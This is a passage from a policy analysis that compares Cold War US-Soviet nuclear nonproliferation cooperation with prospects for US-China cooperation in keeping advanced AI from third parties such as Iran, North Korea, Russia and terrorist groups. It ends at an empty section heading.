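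The Non-Proliferation Treaty initially lacked several of the countries that mattered most. France and China joined only in 1992, and India, Israel and Pakistan have never signed. American officials also saw that a country could legally come close to having a bomb, a condition they called "nuclear pregnancy", then withdraw from the treaty and build one, according to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008).

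### Controlling exports after India's test

In May 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. India called the explosion peaceful, but it showed how a country outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty could use civilian help to build a bomb. Washington wanted supplier countries to tighten their export rules together, so that a buyer refused by one could not buy from another.

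Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, worried that pressing for stricter nuclear export rules would make the United States look like "everyone's maiden aunt". Potter and Bidgood recount that his staff advised getting Soviet support first. They correctly expected Moscow to agree to much of what they wanted. Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll noted at the time that Soviet nuclear export policy was at least as restrictive as American policy. The Soviet Union already required its allies to return used reactor fuel, which contains plutonium, so it could accept stricter rules with little harm to its own exports.

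Seven suppliers of nuclear technology met in London in 1975: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France, West Germany, Canada and Japan. France's presence was important because it had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The group, later named the Nuclear Suppliers Group, published its guidelines in 1978. Members agreed to require buyers of listed equipment and materials to promise not to use them for nuclear explosives, accept inspections of them and protect them from theft. Members also agreed to show restraint in selling enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which extract plutonium from used fuel.

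In one of the group's hardest disagreements, the United States and the Soviet Union were on the same side, against France and West Germany. Washington and Moscow wanted to sell only to countries that accepted inspections of all their nuclear facilities. The two governments could cooperate on denying nuclear technology to third countries even while the United States and its allies maintained an embargo on selling advanced technology to the Soviet bloc.

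The group's rules were voluntary, and it did not meet formally between 1978 and 1991. It now has 48 members.

### The South African test site

In early August 1977 the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to President Jimmy Carter that the Soviet Union had detected a nuclear test site in South Africa. Brezhnev asked for "energetic efforts" to keep a new nuclear power from emerging, according to the National Security Archive's *The Discovery of South Africa's Secret Nuclear Test Site, August 1977* (2023). He also wrote to the British prime minister, James Callaghan. History News Network's *Britain learned of South African nuclear programme from USSR* reports that a Soviet satellite had found the site in the Kalahari Desert, where the South Africans had drilled two 750-foot shafts. Potter and Bidgood think a Soviet spy in the South African navy had probably told Moscow where to look. If so,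 the Soviets risked exposing a valuable source by sharing what they knew.

American officials checked the Soviet report of a suspected nuclear test site in South Africa themselves. On August 10, Christopher sent the White House a draft reply asking Moscow for the site's coordinates, size and layout (*Response to Soviet Message on South Africa*, 1977). Within days American intelligence had confirmed that the facility had many of the features of an underground test site. The State Department (1977) then urged France to help press South Africa, because France and the United States were its most important nuclear suppliers. Carter told Brezhnev on August 15 that American reconnaissance had confirmed the Soviet report, according to the newspaper story *S.A. action eases East-West strain* (Papers Past, August 1977).

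British officials considered Moscow's motives as well as its evidence. Moscow made the accusation just before an international conference in Lagos, where it was likely to make an impact, according to a summary of the British file in *South African Nuclear Situation* (2023). The British still took it seriously and made their own protest in Pretoria alongside the American one. The warning was useful whatever Moscow's motives, because the Americans could verify it.

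South African officials denied the allegations in a stormy meeting. On August 23 Carter publicly called on South Africa to accept international inspections, and the country abandoned its test preparations. Potter and Bidgood consider the episode a success that encouraged the superpowers to cooperate further.

The success was limited. South African officials later said that they had planned to test the device without its uranium core because they still lacked enough enriched uranium. The pressure stopped a visible step toward the bomb but left the program intact, and South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons. It dismantled them around the end of the Cold War, joined the treaty in 1991 and disclosed the program two years later. Washington could have pressed harder in 1977, but it wanted South Africa's help in settling the conflict in neighboring Rhodesia. It also feared losing the chance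 to bring South Africa into the treaty if it cut nuclear ties.

### The consultations of the 1980s

Exchanges like the one over South Africa became routine in the next decade. From late 1982, American and Soviet delegations met about twice a year to discuss nonproliferation. According to Potter and Bidgood, the two governments used the meetings to review any proliferation issue that worried either of them. The subjects included the nuclear programs of particular countries, export rules and the work of the IAEA.

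The US–Soviet consultations on nonproliferation continued through one of the worst periods of the Cold War. In September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a South Korean airliner, killing 269 people. That November Soviet negotiators walked out of talks on nuclear missiles in Europe. The two delegations still worked together at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conference in 1985.

Potter and Bidgood credit personal relationships built over decades for this cooperation, along with agencies whose job was to argue for nonproliferation inside their own governments. For two years in the late 1970s, American and Soviet experts also worked on a ban on radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The ban never took effect, but Potter and Bidgood think the experts' work made it easier to cooperate in other negotiations.

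The subject probably helped too, since neither government had to give up any of its own weapons at these meetings, and most of the meetings were too obscure to be worth canceling in protest. Potter and Bidgood advocate renewed cooperation with Russia and chose cases in which it worked, so their account may make the relationship look smoother than it was.

### Where cooperation failed

Israel was the earliest serious failure. Kennedy had pressed it to accept American visits to its reactor at Dimona, but the visits did not stop the program. In September 1969, President Richard Nixon and Prime Minister Golda Meir reached a private understanding that Israel would not test or announce a bomb and Washington would stop pressing it to sign the treaty.

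Pakistan began its weapons program in the early 1970s and sped it up after India's test. Carter cut off most American aid in April 1979 because Pakistan was secretly building an enrichment plant. Eight months later the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Washington needed Pakistan as a base for supplying the Afghan resistance. In 1981 Ronald Reagan's administration agreed on a $3.2 billion aid package, and Congress waived the sanctions. A 1985 law required the president to certify each year that Pakistan did not have a nuclear device. Reagan and George H. W. Bush did so until 1990, when Bush declined. Soviet troops had left Afghanistan by then. China, then outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty, also helped Pakistan with its bomb. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

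Or Rabinowitz and Nicholas Miller argued in 2015 that American policy toward Israel, South Africa and Pakistan was more consistent than it looks. When Washington could not stop a friendly country's program, it bargained to prevent a test or an announcement, either of which might have led neighbors to seek the bomb. These bargains may have limited the damage, but all three countries still built nuclear weapons.

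Moscow also made exceptions, most notably when it declined to criticize India in 1974. Pakistan's bomb was no less dangerous in 1981 than in 1979, but the US–Soviet rivalry had made Pakistan's cooperation against the Soviet Union much more valuable to Washington. In the model of supplier restraint, this raised *b*, the gain from tolerating the spread.

### Shared interest or alliance politics

Potter and Bidgood (2018) stress shared interest, arguing in *Once and Future Partners* that leaders in both capitals saw proliferation as bad for their own countries even when they agreed on little else. Joseph Nye, who helped run Carter's nonproliferation policy, argued in 1987 that governments partly learn such interests from experience. The Soviet experience with China fits this well, since Moscow became much more careful after helping to arm a country that turned into an enemy.

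Other historians put more weight on alliances. Hal Brands and Roland Popp both link the treaty's creation to the dispute over the Multilateral Force and the superpowers' relations with their allies. Miller (2015) describes two recent versions of the argument. In one, the superpowers wanted to limit their allies' independence. In the other, the treaty was a façade for stopping particular countries, above all West Germany and India, from getting nuclear weapons. Miller gives more weight to the fear that China's bomb would lead one country after another to build its own.

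The diplomatic record partly supports both explanations. Shared interest helps explain why Washington and Moscow kept cooperating for two decades, on export rules and South Africa as well as West Germany. Alliance politics better explains the timing and wording of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The two governments had accepted the principle of non-proliferation by 1961 but could not agree on Articles I and II until Washington was willing to disappoint West Germany.

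The United States and the Soviet Union also had uneven interests in nonproliferation, because many of the countries most likely to build a bomb, including West Germany, Israel, South Korea and Taiwan, were friends of the United States. Washington therefore often had to restrain its own side, which benefited the Soviet Union. It accepted this partly because a nuclear-armed friend would be harder to influence and might drag it into a war.

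### A regime for states

The superpowers built these arrangements mainly to stop governments from getting nuclear weapons. Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does prohibit giving a bomb to any recipient, including a terrorist group. But only states can join the treaty, so it doesn't bind a group that steals nuclear material, and the inspections exist to detect governments that secretly divert material from their civilian programs.

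Governments dealt with theft later and separately. In 1980 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed a convention on protecting nuclear material, but it covered mainly material in international transport. The two superpowers also had locks on their weapons and agreements about nuclear incidents. Broader action against nuclear terrorism came after the Cold War, notably in 2004, when the UN Security Council required all states to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors.

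The precedent therefore applies more directly to rogue states than to terrorists, even though cooperating against terrorists is politically easier. The Cold War offers little evidence on how two rivals would find and stop a small group that already had what it needed.

### Conditions that made cooperation work

Five conditions recur in this history. One case cannot show which of them were essential, but each can be checked against another technology.

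| Condition | Test |
| --- | --- |
| Scarce material | If both rivals withhold something, can a third party still make it or get it elsewhere? |
| Detectable activity | Can each rival discover a forbidden transfer or program by its own means, and in time to stop it? |
| Influence over allies | Can each rival make its friends give up the capability, and will it accept the cost of doing so? |
| Both rivals already armed | Does the agreement leave the two rivals free to keep the capability themselves? |
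| Regular contact | Do officials meet on a schedule, and do the meetings survive a crisis? |

Enriched uranium and plutonium were scarce. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for a bomb, and producing that much usually took a government years and a large industrial plant. But scarcity delayed determined states more often than it stopped them, and China, South Africa and Pakistan all eventually built nuclear weapons.

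Detection was useful but far from reliable. Satellites found the shafts in the Kalahari. But Burr recounts that American analysts expected China's first bomb to use plutonium and were surprised when the test used enriched uranium, which they could not trace. New technologies may be harder to monitor. Replying to Chan in *AI risks from non-state actors*, Michael O'Hanlon of the Brookings Institution notes that computers and biological laboratories lack the large physical footprint that makes arms control easier.

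The superpowers had more influence over allies that depended heavily on them. In the 1970s Washington made South Korea and Taiwan, which relied on it for protection, give up work toward a bomb. It had less success with Israel and chose not to use much of its leverage over Pakistan. Moscow persuaded North Korea to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 by promising it power reactors. North Korea later withdrew and built weapons, so its joining the treaty is weaker evidence of influence than the end of the South Korean and Taiwanese programs.

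The failure of an earlier plan is the best evidence that both rivals had to be armed before they could cooperate. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, proposed international control of atomic energy. The plan required the Soviet Union to stop its own program while the Americans kept their weapons until the system was working, and the Soviets refused. By 1968 both countries had thousands of warheads, and they could agree to deny the bomb to others because the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep building more.

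Regular contact probably made cooperation more durable, but it was not always necessary. Brezhnev's warning about South Africa came five years before the scheduled consultations began. It worked because Moscow had specific evidence, Washington could check it, and someone in each government was prepared to act on a message from the other.

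## Where American and Chinese views of third parties differ

China joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in March 1992, almost 24 years after the United States and the Soviet Union signed it. Before joining, it had helped Pakistan build a nuclear bomb. Since then it has worked with the United States against some dangerous governments and groups and shielded others. That history is probably the best guide to which governments and groups China would help keep from getting advanced AI.

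### From supplier to treaty member

China fought a border war with India in 1962, and Pakistan lost a war to India in 1971. China's help to Pakistan therefore fits Kroenig's account, in which a supplier arms its enemy's enemy. *The Strategic Implications of China's Nuclear Aid to Pakistan* (Dori and Fisher 1998), a paper from the conservative Heritage Foundation, reports that China began supplying highly enriched uranium and training nuclear engineers in the 1970s. China also appears to have supplied a warhead design. It had no say over where the technology went after Pakistan. When Libya gave up its nuclear program, inspectors found bomb plans with Chinese text. The plans had come through the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which also sold enrichment technology to Iran and North Korea.

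China was slow to restrict its nuclear exports to Pakistan. It signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with Pakistan while it was joining the international nuclear bodies (National Security Archive, 2004). Even treaty membership did not end the trade. Intelligence sources quoted in the U.S. Senate's *CHINESE NUCLEAR EXPORTS TO PAKISTAN* (1996) said that China had sold Khan's laboratory 5,000 ring magnets, parts for centrifuges that enrich uranium. The National Security Archive suggests that a Chinese firm may have made this sale without the central government's control. In May 1996, under threat of American sanctions, China promised not to help any nuclear facility that lacked international inspections, but it did not admit selling the magnets (Los Angeles Times, *Nuclear Pledge by China Averts U.S. Sanctions*).

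Washington often gave something in return for such promises. In 1997 Beijing agreed to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran, and President Bill Clinton then cleared the way for American companies to sell reactors to China. In November 2000 the State Department agreed to waive sanctions and consider new satellite exports in exchange for a Chinese pledge on missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service (2002). In the supplier model, a rival uses such concessions to get a supplier to stop helping a state that threatens only the rival. China's wish to be seen as a responsible power probably mattered too.

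The United States supported China's entry into the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2004 even though China did not require Pakistan to open all its nuclear facilities to inspectors, according to Eurasia Review's *China's Nuclear Technology Sales To Pakistan*. The Chinese government has since stopped transferring nuclear and missile items itself, but companies and individuals in China still supply weapons programs in Iran, North Korea and Pakistan, according to US government sources cited in Chomsky's *CRS report warns Chinese entities continue to support Iran, North Korea*. The same gap between government and private conduct could weaken an AI agreement.

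### North Korea

China and Russia are North Korea's only treaty allies, and China accounts for more than 90 percent of North Korea's trade. Even so, China helped the United States pressure North Korea for over a decade.

North Korea announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That August China hosted the first round of the Six-Party Talks, which also included the United States, Russia, Japan and the two Koreas. In September 2005 North Korea promised to abandon its nuclear weapons in return for energy aid and steps toward normal relations. It tested a nuclear bomb thirteen months later. It then returned to the talks, shut down its plutonium reactor in 2007 and blew up the reactor's cooling tower in 2008, but quit the talks for good in April 2009.

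Within a week of North Korea's 2006 nuclear test, China voted for the first UN Security Council sanctions on the program, and it voted for every later round through 2017. The early rounds covered weapons and luxury goods. By the end of 2017, the Council had banned North Korea's exports of coal, iron, seafood and textiles and capped its imports of refined oil at 500,000 barrels a year. China enforced these measures for a time. According to its own customs figures, imports from North Korea fell 88 percent in 2018. Beijing had its own reasons to act, since each test gave Washington an argument for placing missile defenses in South Korea and might have led Seoul or Tokyo to want nuclear weapons.

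Enforcement then weakened. A UN panel of experts reported that ships were delivering banned coal in Chinese waters and passing oil to North Korean tankers at sea. In 2020 American prosecutors charged two Chinese citizens with laundering more than $100 million in cryptocurrency that North Korean hackers had stolen. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions on North Korea that the other thirteen Council members supported, the first veto of its kind since the sanctions began. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the expert panel while China abstained, and the panel closed the next month. The United States, South Korea, Japan and eight other countries, but not China, set up a monitoring team to replace it.

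China voted for UN sanctions on North Korea in 2017 but vetoed new ones in 2022. North Korea's weapons were no less dangerous to China by then, but China's relations with the United States had become much worse, and a hostile or collapsing neighbor would have hurt China more. The United States made a similar choice in 1981, when it waived sanctions over Pakistan's nuclear program because it wanted Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan.

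After the Beijing summit in May 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) said that Trump and Xi had confirmed a shared goal of removing nuclear weapons from North Korea. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (Harding, 2026), which compares the two governments' accounts, lists no such goal on the Chinese side. China had also omitted its usual call for a Korean Peninsula without nuclear weapons from an arms control paper in November 2025. Beijing may still hold the goal privately, but it no longer seems willing to press its ally North Korea in public.

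### Iran

China voted for four rounds of UN sanctions on Iran's nuclear program between 2006 and 2010. It then worked with the United States on the reactor Iran was building at Arak, which could have produced enough plutonium for one or two bombs a year. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran removed the reactor's core and filled it with concrete, and a group led jointly by American and Chinese officials oversaw its redesign to produce far less plutonium. The United States ended this cooperation by leaving the deal in 2018. Britain took over the American role, and in 2020 the Trump administration withdrew the sanctions waivers that had protected foreign companies working on the reactor.

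The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. China condemned the attack but still opposes an Iranian nuclear bomb. The White House said in May that the United States and China agreed on this, and after the September summit in Washington both governments said that Iran should honor its commitment not to develop nuclear weapons, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The wording suits Beijing because it refers to a promise that Iran says it has already made. China also recognizes Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy and rejects the UN sanctions that European governments have moved to restore.

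Over the same months, American officials and news organizations reported many forms of Chinese support for Tehran. *Enabling Iran* (2026), a timeline by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, collects most of these reports. Congress created the commission to monitor China. The quality of the evidence behind the reports varies a lot.

| Reported support | Evidence | How firm it is |
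| --- | --- | --- |
| Oil purchases | Trade and ship-tracking data | Documented |
| AI analysis of satellite images of American bases | Chinese firms' public marketing; US sanctions | Marketing documented; supply to Iranian forces alleged |
| Chemicals for missile fuel | Shipping data and satellite images of two Iranian ships | Likely, but nobody has shown the cargo |
| A spy satellite, TEE-01B | Leaked Iranian documents | Alleged; China denies it |
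| Chipmaking tools | Two unnamed American officials | Alleged |
| Shoulder-launched missiles | Unnamed sources and officials | Alleged; China denies supplying weapons |

The oil trade is the largest item. China bought about 90 percent of Iran's exported oil, according to the commission's *China Iran Fact Sheet* (2026), and the income helps pay for Iran's military. The chipmaking claim is the most relevant to AI. *China's top chipmaker has supplied chipmaking tech to Iran military* (Holland and Alper, 2026) reports officials' claim that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, had been sending chipmaking tools to Iran's military for about a year. The officials did not show that the tools had played any part in the war, and such tools can make chips for many kinds of electronics. Even if the claim is true, it does not mean that Iran can make the advanced chips used to train frontier models.

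Some Chinese actions helped Washington. In April, Iranian officials told the New York Times that China had pushed them to accept a two-week ceasefire. China has also suffered from the war. Its imports of Iranian oil fell from about 1.4 million barrels a day in 2025 to a provisional 534,000 in August, and in July an Iranian strike badly damaged a Chinese company's building in Kuwait. Still, Beijing vetoed a resolution on reopening the Strait of Hormuz, and in May it ordered companies in China not to comply with American sanctions on five Chinese firms that dealt in Iranian oil, the first time it had used that power.

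China appears to want Iran to remain stable, keep selling oil and not build a bomb. An Iranian bomb could start another war along China's oil routes or lead Saudi Arabia to seek one. Iranian hacking of American companies would do China much less harm. Beijing's help on the nuclear question therefore does not imply that it would help keep AI from Iran.

### Terrorists and nuclear material

Cooperation against terrorists has been steadier, as long as neither government had to specify which groups were terrorists. In April 2004 the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every country to pass and enforce laws against non-state actors acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The resolution covers all non-state actors, so the Council did not have to agree on a list of groups or a definition of terrorism.

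China supported the resolution after its sponsors removed a reference to intercepting shipments. It has also stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative, an American-led effort to stop suspicious cargoes. China was willing to accept a duty to police its own territory, but it did not want to give the American navy a new reason to board ships.

The two governments have also removed bomb material from countries where someone might steal it. China had built small research reactors in Ghana and Nigeria that ran on highly enriched uranium. American and Chinese laboratories designed and tested a replacement fuel unsuitable for weapons. The old fuel went back to China from Ghana in 2017 and from Nigeria in 2018. Officials had feared that the jihadist group Boko Haram might reach the Nigerian reactor, in the north of the country.

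Each reactor held only about a kilogram of the uranium, far too little for a bomb. But the work required Chinese and American scientists to share technical details about a Chinese design, and it continued while Trump was starting a trade war with China. China had also sold this type of reactor to Iran, Pakistan and Syria, but the United States and China did not work together to convert those. The program worked in countries that welcomed the help and that the two governments were not at odds over.

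### Who counts as a terrorist

Both governments regard the Islamic State and al-Qaeda as enemies. The Islamic State's Afghan branch killed 13 American troops at Kabul airport in 2021 and attacked a Kabul hotel popular with Chinese visitors in 2022. Both groups are on a UN sanctions list that Washington and Beijing accept.

The United States and China disagree about the East Turkestan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a militant group of Uyghurs, the mostly Muslim people of China's Xinjiang region. Beijing blames it for attacks in China and says it wants to create a separate state. In August 2002, while the Bush administration was seeking Chinese support for its war on terrorism, Washington froze the group's assets. It then joined China in putting the group on the UN sanctions list, and in 2004 the State Department added it to a list that keeps members of terrorist organizations out of the United States.

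The United States and China disagreed about which Uyghurs were dangerous. American forces captured 22 Uyghurs in Afghanistan and Pakistan and held them at Guantánamo Bay. China wanted them back, but the United States feared that China would torture them and found other countries to take them.

In 2020 the State Department removed ETIM from its exclusion list, saying it had seen no credible evidence for more than a decade that the group still existed. China had by then detained a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang in the name of fighting terrorism, and Beijing accused Washington of a double standard. ETIM remains on the UN list. Beijing regards the Turkistan Islamic Party, whose Uyghur fighters helped overthrow the Syrian government in 2024, as the same organization. In June 2025 Washington approved a Syrian plan to take about 3,500 foreign fighters, most of them Uyghurs,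 into the new national army. When the Security Council lifted its sanctions on Syria's new president that November, China alone abstained, citing the foreign fighters.

China has also protected militants whom the United States wanted to sanction. From 2009 to 2019, it blocked UN sanctions on Masood Azhar, whose group Jaish-e-Mohammed operates from Pakistan and attacks India.

The United States lists the Houthis, an Iran-aligned movement that governs much of northern Yemen, as a terrorist organization. In July 2026 the Houthis declared a blockade near the southern entrance to the Red Sea, and China negotiated directly with them for safe passage for its tankers, according to a Reuters report in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's timeline. As long as China can negotiate safe passage for its own ships, it has less reason to help weaken the Houthis.

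A similar problem arises with ordinary criminals, depending on whose citizens are the victims. At the September summit both governments noted recent arrests in fentanyl cases, and Washington welcomed new Chinese controls on two of the drug's ingredients. Both countries also suffer from online scam gangs in Southeast Asia. China has pressed Myanmar since 2023 to hand over tens of thousands of suspects. But American investigators complained in 2025 that Beijing mostly pursued gangs that robbed Chinese people, and that this encouraged others to rob Americans instead.

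### AI in Russia, Iran and North Korea

Russian companies are using Chinese AI models more, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik in *媒体：俄罗斯企业加大对中国大语言模型的使用* (2026). Sputnik cites figures from the business newspaper Kommersant for the cloud service of Yandex, Russia's largest internet company. The Chinese open-weight model families Qwen and DeepSeek handled about 35 percent of the text customers processed there in the first half of 2026, while Yandex's own models handled 54 percent and an American open-weight model from OpenAI handled 7.5 percent. On another Russian service, use of Chinese models in those six months was ten times as high as in all of 2025.

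Russian businesses like these models because they are cheap and can run on Russian computers, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026). Russia is also short of computing power. The Valdai Club, a Russian forum with close ties to the government, argues in a report that Russian developers can learn from China's experience of running AI without the best American chips, according to Sputnik's *报告：俄罗斯企业对中国人工智能模型的兴趣日益增长* (2026). These are commercial uses, and the figures do not show that the Russian military uses Chinese models, though nothing would stop it from downloading them.

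The best physical evidence of foreign AI technology in Russian weapons involves American hardware. Ukrainian specialists found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run AI programs, in a new Russian cruise missile, according to the Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *War&Sanctions* (2026). They also found a Chinese camera in a drone. On July 6 a Russian drone with the same kind of Nvidia module and an experimental autonomous targeting system killed three people near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which cites the New York Times. Ukraine has an interest in publicizing such finds, but a recovered part is better evidence than an unnamed official's claim. The modules are civilian products, and their presence in Russian weapons does not mean that Nvidia or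 Washington allowed the sale.

American models reach these countries too. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes an Iran-linked user who had Claude compile handbooks for targeting US naval forces, with names taken from captions of military photographs. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, one with a planned range of more than 2,000 kilometers. Its one known test flight appears to have failed. A procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to find middlemen in mainland China and Hong Kong who could get European goods past trade controls. Anthropic banned these users, but the group in Yemen had already built simulation tools that worked without Claude.

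AI has made Iran's hackers and propagandists faster without giving them new abilities, according to *AI Has Enhanced Iran's Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026), by the American security company Recorded Future. The report found no independent confirmation that Iran had used AI on the battlefield. It links Iran's progress to Russian drone technology and Russian and Chinese surveillance systems. The Chinese AI service most clearly connected to the war is the satellite analysis sold by MizarVision and similar firms, some of which hold certificates for work with the Chinese military. In May the State Department sanctioned MizarVision and two other companies, alleging that they had helped Iran strike American forces.

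Published cases of misuse probably make American models look more important to Iran than they are. The Washington Institute's *Iran and the AI Threats We Cannot See*, by Hamdi Malik, points out that Iran's use of open-weight models would escape the monitoring that exposed these cases. China leads in such models, so Iranian use of Chinese ones is likely, but this is not evidence that the Chinese government supplied them.

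Less is known about North Korea. Anthropic reported in 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American companies, earning money for the North Korean government. A 2024 study by Hyuk Kim for the website 38 North found that North Korean AI researchers had worked with colleagues in China. Neither finding shows which models are used inside North Korea, and a North Korean agent abroad could download a Chinese model without leaving much trace.

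If these governments also used AI to attack Chinese targets, Beijing would have a stronger reason to cooperate. The Iranian cases that Anthropic describes involve Israelis, Jewish organizations abroad, the US Navy and Iranians themselves. The targets in its main Russian case were mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. But Anthropic does not offer its models in China, and American companies see little of what happens on Chinese networks, so their reports are weak evidence that China has not been targeted.

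### Whom each government has reason to deny

The table sorts the main third parties by whether each government has reason to keep advanced AI from them.

| Third party | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Islamic State, al-Qaeda | Yes | Yes |
| Scam gangs and drug traffickers | Yes, above all those that harm Americans | Yes, above all those that harm Chinese people |
| Uyghur militants | Weakly; it doubts some of China's claims | Yes |
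| The Houthis | Yes | Weakly; it negotiates with them |
| North Korea | Yes | In part; it dislikes the nuclear program but protects the government |
| Iran | Yes | On nuclear weapons; otherwise it protects Iran from pressure |
| Russia | Yes | No; Russia is a valued partner |

China has the least reason to deny AI to Russia. According to *New report tracks how Russia helps China build better drones* (Yurchenko, 2026), Russian designs probably helped shape drones that China unveiled in 2025, and Russian wind tunnels have tested aircraft models for China's main arms maker. China would lose that help if it joined an American effort against Russia.

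The two governments have cooperated most easily under rules that named no country or group, such as Resolution 1540, and similar rules might suit AI. Beijing could refuse to sign a list that includes Iran and still restrict all foreigners' access to its companies' models. Стаценко reports in *Китай может ограничить иностранцам доступ к передовым ИИ-моделям* that Russian technology companies have already considered that possibility and see no cause for panic. Such a restriction would keep new Chinese models from Iran and Russia only if Beijing made no exceptions for its partners, and both countries could still use the models they have already downloaded.

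## What the two governments have said about misuse by third parties

American and Chinese officials have discussed AI since 2023, but they have rarely specified whom they want to keep it from. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the clearest promise on May 14, 2026, when he announced a joint protocol against misuse by non-state actors. China agreed to hold talks but has not publicly endorsed the goal of preventing such misuse. By November, the two governments were talking mainly about AI incidents and human control.

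### Statements from 2023 to 2025

In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China urged countries to combat the misuse of AI by terrorists, extremist forces and international criminal groups. It also wanted developers to keep AI under human control at all times. Chinese leaders were still making both points three years later.

On November 1, 2023, the United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in England. They warned of "intentional misuse" of frontier models and unintended loss of control and were most worried about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They did not say who might misuse the models. Two weeks later President Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in California and agreed to set up government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023).

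Those talks took place in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Xu and Yang (2024) reported in *Mechanism offers platform for China, US to contribute to global AI regulation* that both sides called them "constructive". But the Chinese delegation objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry, and the White House raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" (the People's Republic of China). Misuse was therefore already on the agenda, but the misuser Washington named was the Chinese government rather than a third party.

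The delegations were also poorly matched. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, Washington sent technical experts, led by White House and State Department officials, while Beijing's team included political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests this was because Beijing seemed to regard the dialogue largely as a way to steady the whole relationship, as it had earlier climate talks, while Washington treated it as a specialized channel for managing AI risks. The two governments never held a second round.

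In November 2024 Biden and Xi met in Peru and affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Sandia National Laboratories paper *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes this as the most significant result of the official contacts up to then. The promise covered the two governments' own weapons and did not address third parties.

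In February 2025, a month after Donald Trump returned to office, China signed the joint statement of an AI summit in Paris, but the United States did not. Camp and Bachman noted in April that the new administration had not indicated whether it would continue the dialogue. When Xi met Trump in South Korea that October, he listed AI, telecom fraud and money laundering among the areas where cooperation looked promising.

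### Two accounts of the Beijing summit

Trump visited Beijing five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos. In a CNBC interview during the summit, Bessent said the two "AI superpowers" would discuss best practices to "make sure nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", according to Semafor. He did not describe the protocol in any detail.

Taken literally, Bessent's wording would have required Chinese companies to stop publishing the weights of their best models. There is no sign that he or anyone else said so in Beijing.

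China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described the same day differently. In its readout, *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), Xi proposed more exchanges on health, agriculture, tourism and law enforcement, but there is no mention of AI.

China confirmed the talks on May 19, in answer to a reporter's question. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the two leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). He said the dialogue was meant to promote the development of AI and improve its governance. He did not mention a protocol or non-state actors.

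From May onward, only the American side had publicly tied the bilateral talks to non-state actors. This doesn't show that China had rejected Bessent's aim, because foreign ministries often confirm as little as they can, and in 2023 China had called for action against terrorist misuse.

Since Geneva, the trade negotiators had also taken over coordination of the AI talks, which is why a treasury secretary was making the announcements. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai explained that after many rounds of trade talks, these negotiators had the most regular and stable channel between the two governments. They also expected the dialogue to lean toward trade-related subjects, including export controls. Using a channel that already works is helpful, but it leaves talks on AI misuse to officials whose main business is tariffs and market access, and who may be tempted to trade concessions on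 one for concessions on the other.

### China's words in Shanghai

At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, which China hosted in Shanghai in July, Xi devoted one of the four parts of his keynote speech to safety. He called on countries to "prevent abuses and malicious use" of AI and to keep it under human control, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* by Xiao Qian (2026), deputy director of a security studies center at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Xiao adds that the chair's statement called for more cooperation against the abuse of AI by terrorist organizations, extremist groups and transnational criminal networks.

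That list closely matches the one in China's 2023 initiative, so it was probably not a reply to Bessent. Nor was it a promise to the United States, because a chair's statement gives the host's view of a meeting and does not bind the countries that attend. China made this statement, its most specific about terrorists, at a conference it was using to build support for its own approach to AI governance. At the same conference it launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which some American policy experts regard as a rival to Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on technology supply chains.

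In June the Trump administration had also issued an executive order and a presidential memorandum on AI security, which Xiao describes as covering cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and malicious use of advanced AI. Both governments had thus written about the danger from third parties, but they had no joint text.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

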